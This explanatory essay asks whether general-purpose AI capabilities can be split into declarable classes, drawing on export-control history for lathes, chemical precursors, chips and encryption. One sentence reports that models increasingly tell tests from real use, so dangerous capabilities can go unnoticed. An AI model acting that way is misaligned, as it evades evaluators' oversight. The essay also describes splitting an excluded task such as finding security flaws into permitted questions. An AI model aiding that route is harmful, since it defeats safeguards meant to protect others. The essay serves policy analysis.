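# Can the capabilities of general-purpose AI models be divided into declarable classes?

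## What it means to declare what a model can do

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task that its developer did not specifically build it for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Some of a general-purpose model's capabilities are dangerous if misused, and governments and developers have looked for ways to offer the useful capabilities without the dangerous ones. One method is to define classes of capability in advance, have the developer declare which ones a model falls into, and attach permissions to the classes. Export control has worked this way for decades with dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military or weapons uses. Whether the method carries over to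 AI depends on what a class of capability is, and on whether a user who keeps to the permitted classes can still get capabilities outside them.

Suppose a model receives three requests. A lawyer asks it to translate a contract from Portuguese into English. A programmer asks it to repair a program that crashes whenever a customer's name is very long. A third person submits the same program and asks whether a stranger could use it to break into the computer it runs on. A government might class these tasks as translation, software repair and the search for security flaws, and want the first two open to everyone and the third open only to vetted security firms. But the classes overlap, because a crash on over-long input is a classic sign of a security flaw, and a good explanation of the crash tells the programmer much of what the third person wanted to know. Translation could also help an attacker,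 since a model that can translate a Portuguese contract can probably translate a Portuguese manual on breaking into computers.

### Capabilities, classes and scope

A capability here means a kind of task that a model can complete, at a stated success rate and with stated tools. Bengio and colleagues' definition has the same parts: the tasks, how competently the system performs them, and under what conditions. Without the rate, "this model can find security flaws" is true both of a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and of one that succeeds every time. The tools matter as much, because a model that can't fix a program by reading it may succeed once it can run the program and see the error. Developers often surround a model with extra software, known as scaffolding, such as a calculator or a means of running programs, so a declaration about the model alone can understate what an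 ordinary user gets.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts the idea formally. A model M has a capability if

E[ m(M; q, p) ] ≥ τ

where q is a query drawn from some collection of queries, p is a way of phrasing the prompt, m is a score for the model's answer, E is the average over queries and phrasings, and τ is a threshold. The average must also hold up when the wording changes slightly. This is precise, but it leaves a good deal to whoever picks the queries. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 90% of small web programs and in 2% of operating-system code, and the threshold is 50%. A test made of web programs puts the model in the class "can find security flaws". A test that mixes the two kinds equally gives 46% and keeps it out.

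The same paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention inside the model can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training. A model that declines to look for security flaws may have a latent capability to do so. Refusal in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence for declaring that a model cannot do a task.

A declared class is a category, written down in advance, that a developer or exporter states an item belongs to. A user's scope is the set of task classes that the user may have a model perform. For example, a lawyer's scope might include only one of three classes, translation, while a security firm using the same model might have all three in its scope.

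The tidiest set of classes is a partition, in which every task falls into exactly one class. Partitions of tasks are easy to construct, and constructing one does not require looking at a model. Any yes-or-no question about a task splits all tasks into two groups, and n such questions split them into at most 2ⁿ. If a task seems to fit two classes, a rule of precedence can assign it to one of them, and a class for "everything else" can hold the tasks that fit none.

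It is an open question whether a model's abilities divide into the same classes. Training repeatedly adjusts one large set of numbers, the model weights, and the same weights produce the translation, the repair and the search for flaws. The weights contain no separate entry for each class that a developer could delete. One ability, such as following what a program does with its input, may serve tasks in several classes. A class may also include both tasks that the model does well and tasks that it cannot do at all.

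*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) partitions tasks by the probability that a given model solves them within a fixed computing budget. Tasks with a probability near zero are out of reach, tasks above a chosen lower bound are reliably solvable, and the model's results vary most on the tasks in between. Every task falls into one of these three groups, but the boundaries move whenever training changes the model's weights, and they need not follow subject matter. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image. A class such as "translation" or "software repair" would probably include tasks from all three groups. Experiments that try to remove one ability and leave the rest bear more directly on whether capabilities can be divided into classes, and a later section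 covers them.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access by refusing unvetted users' requests to search for flaws, although the model can still do it. That restriction lasts only while the company keeps the weights to itself, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Restricting access is therefore a separate question from classifying tasks or abilities. A regulator could do it well or badly even with a perfect sorting of tasks and a model whose abilities cannot be separated.

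### How an exporter classifies a machine tool

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (financing a weapons programme, for instance).

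Classification determines only what the item is. The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, the US list that describes, by technical properties, items whose export may need a licence. Each entry has a five-character code called the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first digit gives a broad category, the letter a product group and the last three digits the particular entry. Exporters can get the number from the manufacturer, work it out themselves, or ask BIS for an official ruling.

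Suppose a company wants to sell a computer-controlled lathe abroad. Its data sheet gives two axes that can move in coordination to cut a curved profile, each with 600 mm of travel, and a "unidirectional positioning repeatability" of 0.8 micrometres on the better axis. The figure describes how closely the axis comes back to the same point when it approaches from the same side, so smaller is better. The company turns to entry 2B001, where the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), paragraph 2B001.a covers lathes with two or more coordinated axes if at least one linear axis meets either of these figures:

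- 0.9 micrometres or better, where the axis has less than 1.0 m of travel
- 1.1 micrometres or better, where it has 1.0 m of travel or more

The lathe falls inside the class because the figure for its better axis is 0.8 micrometres. At 1.0 micrometres it would fall outside, although a longer lathe with the same figure on a 1.2 m axis would fall inside.

The list also specifies how to determine the number. Instead of testing every machine, the builder may take five machines of one model, measure each axis by an international standard, ISO 230-2:2014, and use the average. Measurement uncertainty is left out of the calculation. If a model falls outside the entry by 0.7 micrometres or less, the builder should reconfirm its accuracy every eighteen months. A buyer, a builder and an official can each measure the resulting figure.

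If 2B001 does not fit, the company tries other entries, including 2B201 and 2B991, to which 2B001 refers. The lathe is classified as EAR99 only if no entry on the list describes it. EAR99 is the residual category for items that are subject to the regulations but not listed. BIS calls it a "basket", and because of it every item under the regulations has a class. If a lathe can also mill, the exporter must check it against the paragraphs for both turning and milling, according to eCFR. The exporter is responsible for the classification, and getting it wrong does not excuse shipping without a licence.

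Whether a sale needs a licence then depends on the destination. Entry 2B001 has three reasons for control: national security, nuclear non-proliferation (with exceptions, such as lathes that take workpieces no wider than 35 mm) and anti-terrorism. Each reason corresponds to a column in a table of countries. If any of those columns has an X in the row for the buyer's country, the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies.

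The exporter then checks the user and the use. These checks also apply to unlisted items. Most EAR99 goods can be exported without a licence, but not to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. Rules that require a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected use or user are called catch-all rules, which the next section covers. BIS keeps these checks separate from classification. It will advise on whether a particular use, user or destination needs a licence, but that advice does not commit it to granting one. The licence requirement can also change even if the lathe does not. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend controls on certain listed organisations to their affiliates. If the suspension lapses, a sale to such an affiliate could need a licence in January that it did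 not need in December, under the same ECCN.

Paragraph 2B001.a classifies lathes by their accuracy, not by the parts they will cut. Accuracy is a proxy for the jobs that worry governments. The entry excludes some special-purpose machines, including those for making dental prostheses or crankshafts, but only if they are limited to that job. An accurate all-purpose lathe is still covered, even if a dental laboratory buys it for peaceful work. A general-purpose model is much more like the all-purpose lathe than like the special-purpose machines.

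### Three tests for a declared class

The lathe example suggests three tests for any scheme that sorts items into classes and relies on the result. Later sections apply these tests to chemicals, encryption, chips and AI models.

An item passes the separation test if it can have the listed property without the unlisted ones, and the reverse. Lathes pass easily, since a builder can make one that turns metal well at 5 micrometres and falls outside the entry. For the model with three requests, the test is whether a developer could supply the ability to repair software without the ability to search for security flaws, and the reverse. The crashing program gives some reason for doubt, because the model has to find the defect to repair it, and that defect may be the security flaw.

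The recognition test is whether an examiner can tell from the item, before anyone uses it, which class it belongs to. An examiner can classify a lathe with a measuring instrument and the ISO procedure, but has to run tests on a model, and Bengio and colleagues report several obstacles to doing so. Developers often cannot predict which new capabilities a model will acquire. Benchmark results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

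Some schemes classify each request rather than the model, so the examiner has to recognise which class a request belongs to. The question "Why does this program crash on long names?" reads the same whether it comes from a programmer trying to fix the bug or an intruder trying to exploit it.

The limitation test is whether keeping to the permitted classes in fact prevents the excluded outcomes. It matters most, because a scheme can have clear, easily recognised classes and still fail to stop anything. Let S be a user's scope, let P(t | S) be the rate at which a user with exactly that access completes task t, and let c be a ceiling that somebody has set in advance. The scope limits the model if

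P(t | S) < c for every excluded task t.

The rate depends on both the user and the model. Some people can find security flaws without any AI, and for them the rate may exceed the ceiling whatever the scope. An uplift study accounts for this by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have, for example, only the internet. For tasks that people can already do unaided, it makes more sense to set the ceiling on the difference between the two groups' rates. Developers have faced judgements of this kind. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

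The rate also needs a stated number of attempts. A user who succeeds 5% of the time, can recognise a success, and makes twenty independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Because the ceiling applies to every excluded task, a single one with a success rate above it shows that the scope fails. Passing any finite number of tests does not show that the scope holds for all the untested tasks.

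### Building an excluded task from permitted ones

The hardest part of the limitation test is that tasks have parts. Suppose the search for security flaws is excluded and software repair is permitted. A patient user can ask what a function does, which inputs it accepts, what happens when an input is too long, and what the resulting error message means. Each of these is an ordinary question about a program. Suppose that ten such steps add up to the excluded task, and that the model completes each of them 95% of the time. The user then completes the whole task with probability

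0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

or about 60%, without once leaving the permitted classes. If the user can tell when a step has failed and tries it once more, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 97.5%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Real steps are seldom independent. If each of the ten steps succeeds in 95% of complete runs, the whole task could succeed in as few as 50% of runs (if no two steps ever fail in the same run) or as many as 95% (if the steps all fail in the same runs). Dependence can therefore change the answer substantially, but even 50% would be far above any ceiling a regulator is likely to choose. The example also assumes that the user knows which ten steps to take. A user who doesn't would have to get the plan from somewhere, perhaps from the model, and a scheme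 would have to specify whether planning is a permitted task.

The 95% depends on how an examiner measures it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task in three conditions: with no help on the earlier tasks, with correct answers to them, and with false answers to them. A test that gives the model a correct starting point for each step measures the second condition. In a real chain, the model or the user carries earlier results forward, including any errors, so the success rate on a later step may be lower. It may not fall far, though, because according to the paper even a false earlier answer may sometimes guide the model's reasoning.

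A developer could in principle meet the ceiling by making the model worse at the permitted steps. If the steps are independent and the model can't retry them, keeping success on the ten-step task below 10% would require keeping success on each step below about 79%. The model would then also fail at least one step in five for programmers making legitimate repairs.

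## Chemicals and machine tools: control lists and rules for unlisted goods

During its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, Iraq equipped its chemical, nuclear and missile programmes largely with foreign dual-use goods, some of which were not on Western control lists. Because of these purchases, governments added rules to their lists that depend on how a buyer will use an item. Since November 2026, a US rule of this type has applied to the chips that run AI models.

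### Ordinary goods for weapons programmes

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in inks and textile dyes, and also a precursor of mustard gas (an ingredient for making it). Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes of it from Western suppliers in the 1980s, and in March 1984 a United Nations mission found evidence of mustard gas attacks on Iranian troops. The solvent fails the separation test because any thiodiglycol that works in ink can also be made into mustard gas. A laboratory can easily identify the chemical, but it can't tell from a sample whether a drum is going to an ink factory or a weapons plant.

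In 1985 Australia brought together fifteen countries that wanted to stop their companies from supplying chemical weapons programmes. The Australia Group agrees on common lists of chemicals, and later of equipment and biological agents, and each member enforces them through its own licensing law. Companies can still export a listed precursor, but they must apply for a licence, so that an official can check whether the buyer, the amount and the stated purpose are consistent before the shipment leaves.

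Machine tools raised a similar problem. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes the exports of Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker, to Iraq's arms, missile and nuclear programmes. A British intelligence official testified that the machines could have served other purposes, but the software and cutting tools sent with them were specifically for making arms. In 1989 and early 1990 the company also made parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from drawings that Iraq supplied. The accessories and drawings showed what the work was for. Control lists classify machine tools by accuracy, which would have been the same in a car factory. An examiner of a general-purpose AI model might likewise learn more about a user's purpose from the tools and instructions the user adds than from the model.

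Licensing decisions were also a weak point. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. The Wisconsin Project's *Study* reports that the Pentagon warned Commerce in late 1986 about missile and weapons work at a site called Sa'ad 16, and that Commerce later approved about $1.6 million of computers, electronics and test equipment for organisations linked to the site. A better list would not have changed the decisions in the licensed cases, because the exporters had applied as the rules required and officials approved the sales.

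### The Consarc furnaces

The Consarc Corporation of New Jersey makes furnaces that melt metals at very high temperatures. In the late 1980s, Iraqi officials told the company that they wanted furnaces to make artificial hips and knees and to research materials, according to *White House Fearing Intentions Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq*, a July 1990 report by the news agency JTA. Consarc's president, Raymond Roberts, thought the equipment suited those purposes.

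Milhollin (1990), in *Testimony*, told a congressional subcommittee that the main item, a "skull" furnace, could also melt titanium for missile nose cones and might be able to melt plutonium and uranium for bomb cores. The furnaces in the order would together have formed a production line far larger than artificial limbs required. (Milhollin counted four furnaces, two of them from Consarc's British subsidiary; JTA reported five, and MEES's *US Blocks Export of Industrial Furnaces to Iraq* (1990) three.) An official who looked at only one furnace could miss the scale of the order. Milhollin added that Iraq bought its components from different suppliers, one at a time, in the hope that nobody would see the total. An AI user can similarly split an excluded task into permitted questions.

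In 1989 Consarc told the Commerce Department that it planned to sell Iraq a skull furnace that could aid a nuclear programme. Commerce replied that the sale needed no licence. Milhollin thought this was probably a mistake, since skull furnaces were still on the US list. In June 1990 the State Department alerted the Customs Service, which put a twenty-day hold on the shipment. On 1 July, before the hold ran out, the United States and its allies dropped thirty categories of equipment, including skull furnaces, from their common control list. When the White House blocked the sale on 19 July, the furnaces were in crates and no list entry covered them.

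The only rule that could still cover the furnaces was Section 778.3 of the export regulations, which required a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew or had reason to know that the buyer would use it to make nuclear weapons. Commerce sent Consarc a letter requiring it to apply for a licence. JTA reported that officials told Roberts they were concerned about "the intentions of the end user", not the nature of the equipment. MEES, a newsletter on the Middle East, reported that the Pentagon and the senators who urged the block had cited evidence that the furnaces were going to a military complex south of Baghdad. Consarc later asked a court for a $66.5 million fraud judgment against Iraq, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N.J. Firm Seeks Fraud Judgment Against Iraq*.

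The nuclear end-use rule dated from the early 1980s. In the speech *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), a Commerce Department export policy analyst, explains that the government discovered around the time of the Gulf War that Iraq had also used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In late 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, to take effect by 16 February 1991. It extended the licence requirement to exports that might contribute to those weapons. It also put worldwide controls on fifty chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons, and set penalties for US citizens who knowingly help to spread missiles or chemical weapons. The government therefore lengthened its list and added catch-all rules at the same time. In 2002 the Australia Group's members agreed to adopt their own catch-all rules.

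### The Chemical Weapons Convention's two layers

Export rules cover goods that cross a border. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, also covers what a country makes and keeps at home. It combines a broad ban with a set of lists, which serve different purposes.

The ban rests on the general purpose criterion. Article II of the treaty, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities of the chemicals are consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily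 incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition does not depend on a list, so it covers substances that nobody has yet made.

A holder therefore needs a permitted purpose, and the types and quantities of chemicals it holds must be consistent with that purpose. Suppose a dye works uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and keeps 10 tonnes in its warehouse. The purpose is permitted and the amount fits it. If the same works held 4,000 tonnes, a hundred years' supply, the amount would be inconsistent with the stated purpose. An inspector can measure the stock but can't observe the holder's intent. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, describes the condition on types and quantities as an objective element that protects against abuse of the condition on intent.

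The lists are called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or otherwise pose a high risk, and that have little or no permitted use, according to the WTO. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities, according to the *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's National Authority CWC. Schedule 2 lies between them. Each schedule has its own thresholds for declaration. Governments submit the declarations to the OPCW on behalf of the plants on their territory.

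| Schedule | Example | What a government must declare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any permitted production, except under 100 g a year at a laboratory for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Plants that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical (1 tonne for thiodiglycol) |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

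A government need not declare a plant that uses 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year, because that amount is below the threshold. Holding the 900 kg for a weapon would still violate the ban. The schedules are meant to guide inspections, and the treaty's annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (text printed by the Parliament of Canada).

### Novichok

The two layers were tested in 2018. On 4 March, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. That June, a second incident with the same chemical led to a death. Britain told the OPCW that Russia was very probably implicated, which Russia denied. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that open publications had suggested for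 years that Soviet scientists had investigated nerve agents more toxic than those in Schedule 1. The schedules nevertheless did not change between 1997 and 2020.

The ban covered the attack anyway, because a Novichok is a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. OPCW-designated laboratories also recognised the agent without needing a schedule entry. They independently analysed samples from Salisbury and confirmed that its molecular structure matched what Britain had reported. In the terms of the limitation test, the rule correctly classified the poisoning as prohibited but did not prevent it.

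Before Novichoks were listed, a laboratory that made one for permitted research did not have to report it as a Schedule 1 chemical. The OPCW therefore had less reason to visit and less declared information to check its findings against. It is doubtful that an earlier listing would have helped much. Britain accused Russia of failing for many years to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, and a government that hides a whole programme is unlikely to report it because one more chemical has been scheduled.

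Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia objected at first but agreed after other countries accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The treaty's members approved the changes on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, twenty-seven months after the attack in Salisbury. The new entries describe families of related chemicals, so they also cover some variants.

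The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) lists the duties that followed from the change. From 7 June 2020, governments had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the newly listed chemicals. By 2 October, they had to declare any undeclared facility where work with these chemicals was already under way and planned to continue in 2021. An initial inspection would follow as soon as possible. Governments had to declare new facilities at least 180 days before work began. These duties give inspectors a record to check, though they don't make a Novichok harder to synthesise.

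Two months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, with another Novichok. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly scheduled ones in structure but was not itself on the schedules. Chemists who knew what they were looking for had missed a close relative, even with an entry written to cover families of molecules. Kelle concludes that list-based approaches have inherent limits as a way to implement a general prohibition, and recommends that governments reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion. A list of AI capabilities would face the same difficulty with new variants, and would have nothing as exact as a molecular structure to define its families.

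### How a catch-all rule works

Take the lathe from the previous section, with a repeatability of 1.0 micrometres, just outside entry 2B001. Suppose that no other entry describes it, so that it is EAR99, and that a trading company in a country under no embargo orders three. The control list requires no licence. The exporter still has to work through Part 744 of the US regulations, which contains the rules on end uses and end users:

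1. It asks what the lathes will make. Section 744.2 covers nuclear weapons and certain other nuclear activities, section 744.3 missiles and drones, and section 744.4 chemical and biological weapons. Other sections cover particular users and military uses.
2. It asks what it knows. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.
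3. It looks for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. For example, the buyer may decline routine installation and training, or give a freight company as the final destination. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer.
4. If it finds a red flag, it makes enquiries. If these don't resolve the doubt, it should hold the sale or apply for a licence.
5. If it knows of a prohibited use, it must apply for a licence before shipping, however ordinary the lathe.

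BIS can also settle the matter itself by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. From then on the company can't plead ignorance. Nilsson traces the practice to exporters' complaints that they did not know which users and uses worried the government. Agencies review a proposed sale together, and BIS then informs the exporter privately or publishes the buyer's name in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rule changes, which puts all exporters on notice. (The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to the AI developer Anthropic has a later section to itself.)

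Commerce refers applications to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. According to Nilsson, they weigh whether the item suits its stated use, what it could contribute to a weapons programme, the assurances offered, the licensing history of seller and buyer, the risk of diversion and the record of the buyer's country. Few of these factors concern the item itself. US rules also apply to people, so a US engineer may not knowingly help with such a weapons programme even if no US goods are involved.

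The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 has similar rules in four articles. Under Article 4, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. An exporter that is aware of such a use but has not been informed must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion, so whether suspicion is enough depends on the country the exporter ships from.

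Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters are expected to act on their own due diligence findings. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, including through a national list. Under Article 10, if one member state has listed an item, the authority in another can require authorisation for the same item by informing the exporter that its intended use is of concern.

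Military end use is a separate trigger. The EU rule applies to destinations under an arms embargo. It covers putting an item into military equipment, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes it. Under Article 4, the lathe could be sold to a tractor factory in an embargoed country without authorisation, but an exporter who knew that it would be used to make gun barrels would have to notify the authority. The United States has similar rules for certain countries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, which dates from after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, describes one under which transfers within Iraq to a military user, or for a military use, generally needed a licence.

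The catch-alls have to cover most US exports, according to Nilsson's figures. In 1980 Commerce processed 175,000 individual licences. By 1999, after the decontrols at the end of the Cold War, it processed fewer than 13,000. More than 95% of US exports were unlisted EAR99 items.

These numbers measure exposure, and neither they nor a count of refused licences would measure success. An exporter who turns down a suspicious customer never files an application, and neither does one who overlooks the warning signs, so the number of refusals can be the same whether a catch-all rule works well or fails. Refusals were uncommon even for listed goods. Milhollin told Congress in 1990 that Commerce granted well over 90% of applications for dual-use items on the list.

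### Objections to catch-all rules

Exporters complain that they can't tell in advance what the law requires. A company can check a lathe's specifications against 2B001, but it has no comparable way to check what a customer intends. Nilsson conceded that the "know" standard made the rules challenging and that they had at times burdened both government and industry. The government responded with the lists of red flags, the letters and the published names of risky buyers. These help, but each published name turns part of the catch-all back into a list, with the same delays as other lists, and a buyer can get around it by setting up a new company under a different name.

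A more serious weakness of catch-all rules is that they depend on information officials may not have. The government heard about the Iraqi furnaces because Consarc had asked about them. Milhollin pointed out that if Iraq ordered another skull furnace from a different supplier the following week, that supplier would not need a licence, and without an application the government would not learn of the order in time to send a letter. Consarc could also sell to other countries with nuclear ambitions, because it had received no notice about them. If a good is on a control list, the seller must apply for a licence for every sale, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

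Using a catch-all can also harm diplomatic relations. To stop the furnaces, the US government had to declare that Iraq was going to use them to make atomic bombs. Milhollin expected such a declaration to do more harm with a friendlier government, such as Pakistan's or Israel's. The later EU rule eased this problem by applying where an item "may be" intended for a weapons programme, so an authority can act on a risk without declaring that the item will be used for weapons. But the lower standard makes it harder for exporters to predict which goods the rule will cover, since many ordinary goods may be useful to a weapons programme.

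Countries also apply these rules unevenly. In 1990 Britain held up the two furnaces in Scotland, but Milhollin doubted that it could legally have done so without the United Nations embargo on Iraq, because most European governments controlled only what was on the allies' common list. Control lists had similar gaps. The United States required a licence to send krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, to Iraq but not to Romania, from where Iraq could have bought them. Nilsson argued that all responsible countries should adopt catch-all rules. The EU's regulation goes some way towards this by giving its members common triggers and requiring them to consult about one another's refusals, but each national authority still uses its own intelligence to decide what to tell its exporters.

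These objections support keeping both types of rule. A list gives officials routine information about a narrow set of goods, while a catch-all lets them control any other goods if they happen to learn enough. Neither can replace the other. The furnaces, for example, came off the list a few weeks before they were due to be shipped.

### Chips and the November 2026 rule

For years, US export controls did not stop companies in China from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received results, and no hardware crossed a border. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that closes part of this gap. The Treasury Department and the National Security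 Council wrote the rule, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

The new section 744.24 is an end-use rule. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it has knowledge that they are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The rule also covers supply to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity that a later section explains. That is the capacity of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that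 share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre first serves local customers and later supplies more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Centres that already served such customers have ninety days to get one from 19 November, when the rule took effect. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the requirement for these five countries if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

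Most of these conditions concern who gets the computing power and how much. An operator can check ownership records, and an auditor can count chips and read rental contracts. One exemption depends instead on what the chips are used for. The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exemption on the grounds that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

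Here the rule limits a general-purpose chip to a declared class of use, though the same chip can rank shoes for a retailer or train a language model. The "robust due diligence" it requires on customers, including their direct and indirect owners, can establish that a customer is a Chinese retailer but not what the retailer is running. The usual red flags help little, because large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance both run recommender systems and develop general-purpose AI models. Unlike the bakery's order for a computer, a large order for AI chips fits their business either way.

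Partial misuse would be harder still to notice. Suppose a retailer rents 36,000,000 units of capacity, three times the threshold, for a recommender system that is busy for only sixteen hours a day. In the other eight hours, the idle chips could do as much computing as a centre at the threshold does in a full day. If the retailer misused the chips during those hours, its declaration would still be true for most of the day, and the recommender system would work normally whenever an inspector tried it.

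An operator could watch for this without inspecting the customer's programs, by recording how many chips are active, when, and how much data passes between them. Serving recommendations produces many short requests that rise and fall with the number of people online, while training a large language model can keep thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. These patterns help distinguish the two uses but don't settle every case, because companies also train their recommender systems, and a long training run could be for either kind of model.

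Inspecting the programs would give better evidence. A data centre could run only software that an independent auditor had approved, and keep logs that neither the customer nor the operator could alter. The customer would have to show the auditor some of its most valuable trade secrets, and the auditor would have to repeat the work whenever the software changed. An operator that wanted to keep a large customer might not check carefully, so someone would have to check the operator too.

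Governments have tried to restrict computers to declared uses before. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush approved several exports of high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, and the White House required stringent safeguards to ensure that the buyers used them only for peaceful civilian purposes. Milhollin explained at the time why this would be difficult with a supercomputer that a Brazilian company wanted for designing aircraft. Programs that calculate the flow of air around an aircraft's nose and wings are essentially the same as those that calculate the forces on a missile, so an inspector who read the code could not tell which of the two it was being used for. Recommender systems and language models often differ more than these programs do. But some recommender systems now use the same kind of neural network as language models, and a program that predicts a shopper's next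 purchase can share much of its code with one that predicts the next word in a text.

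## Encryption: classifying a function found in most software

Encryption controls depend on what a product can do, so they are closer to the problem of classifying a model's capabilities than the exemption for recommender systems, which depends on what a customer runs on a chip. Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of a key can read. It hides a bank transfer from thieves in the same way that it hides a smuggler's messages from the police. Nearly every phone, browser and office program now uses it, and much of the current US encryption rules consists of ways for products to leave the controlled class.

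### From the munitions list to the shops

Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports under the rules for weapons. In a memorandum that November (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996), President Clinton transferred encryption to the Commerce Control List, except for products designed or adapted for military use. The change took effect on 30 December. In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) explained that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not for any ideas the code might convey.

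The rules sorted products mainly by the length of the key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper who can find no flaw in the method has to try them one by one. At a billion keys a second, trying them all takes about 18 minutes for a 40-bit key, 2.3 years for a 56-bit key and 585 years for a 64-bit key. The Bureau set these conditions:

- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could leave the encryption controls after a one-time review, which might take only seven days.
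- Products with keys of up to 56 bits could go abroad for two years if the exporter made satisfactory commitments to "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Exporters had to renew this permission every six months.
- Key recovery products could go to all but seven countries after a one-time review.
- Other encryption products needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decided case by case.

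An examiner could read the key length from the product, but permission to export a 56-bit product also depended on the company's business plan.

Faster computers soon made the thresholds obsolete. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Foreign companies also sold encryption, and the US had procedures for relaxing export controls when comparable foreign products were available. Clinton had exempted encryption from those procedures because he determined that US exports could still do harm.

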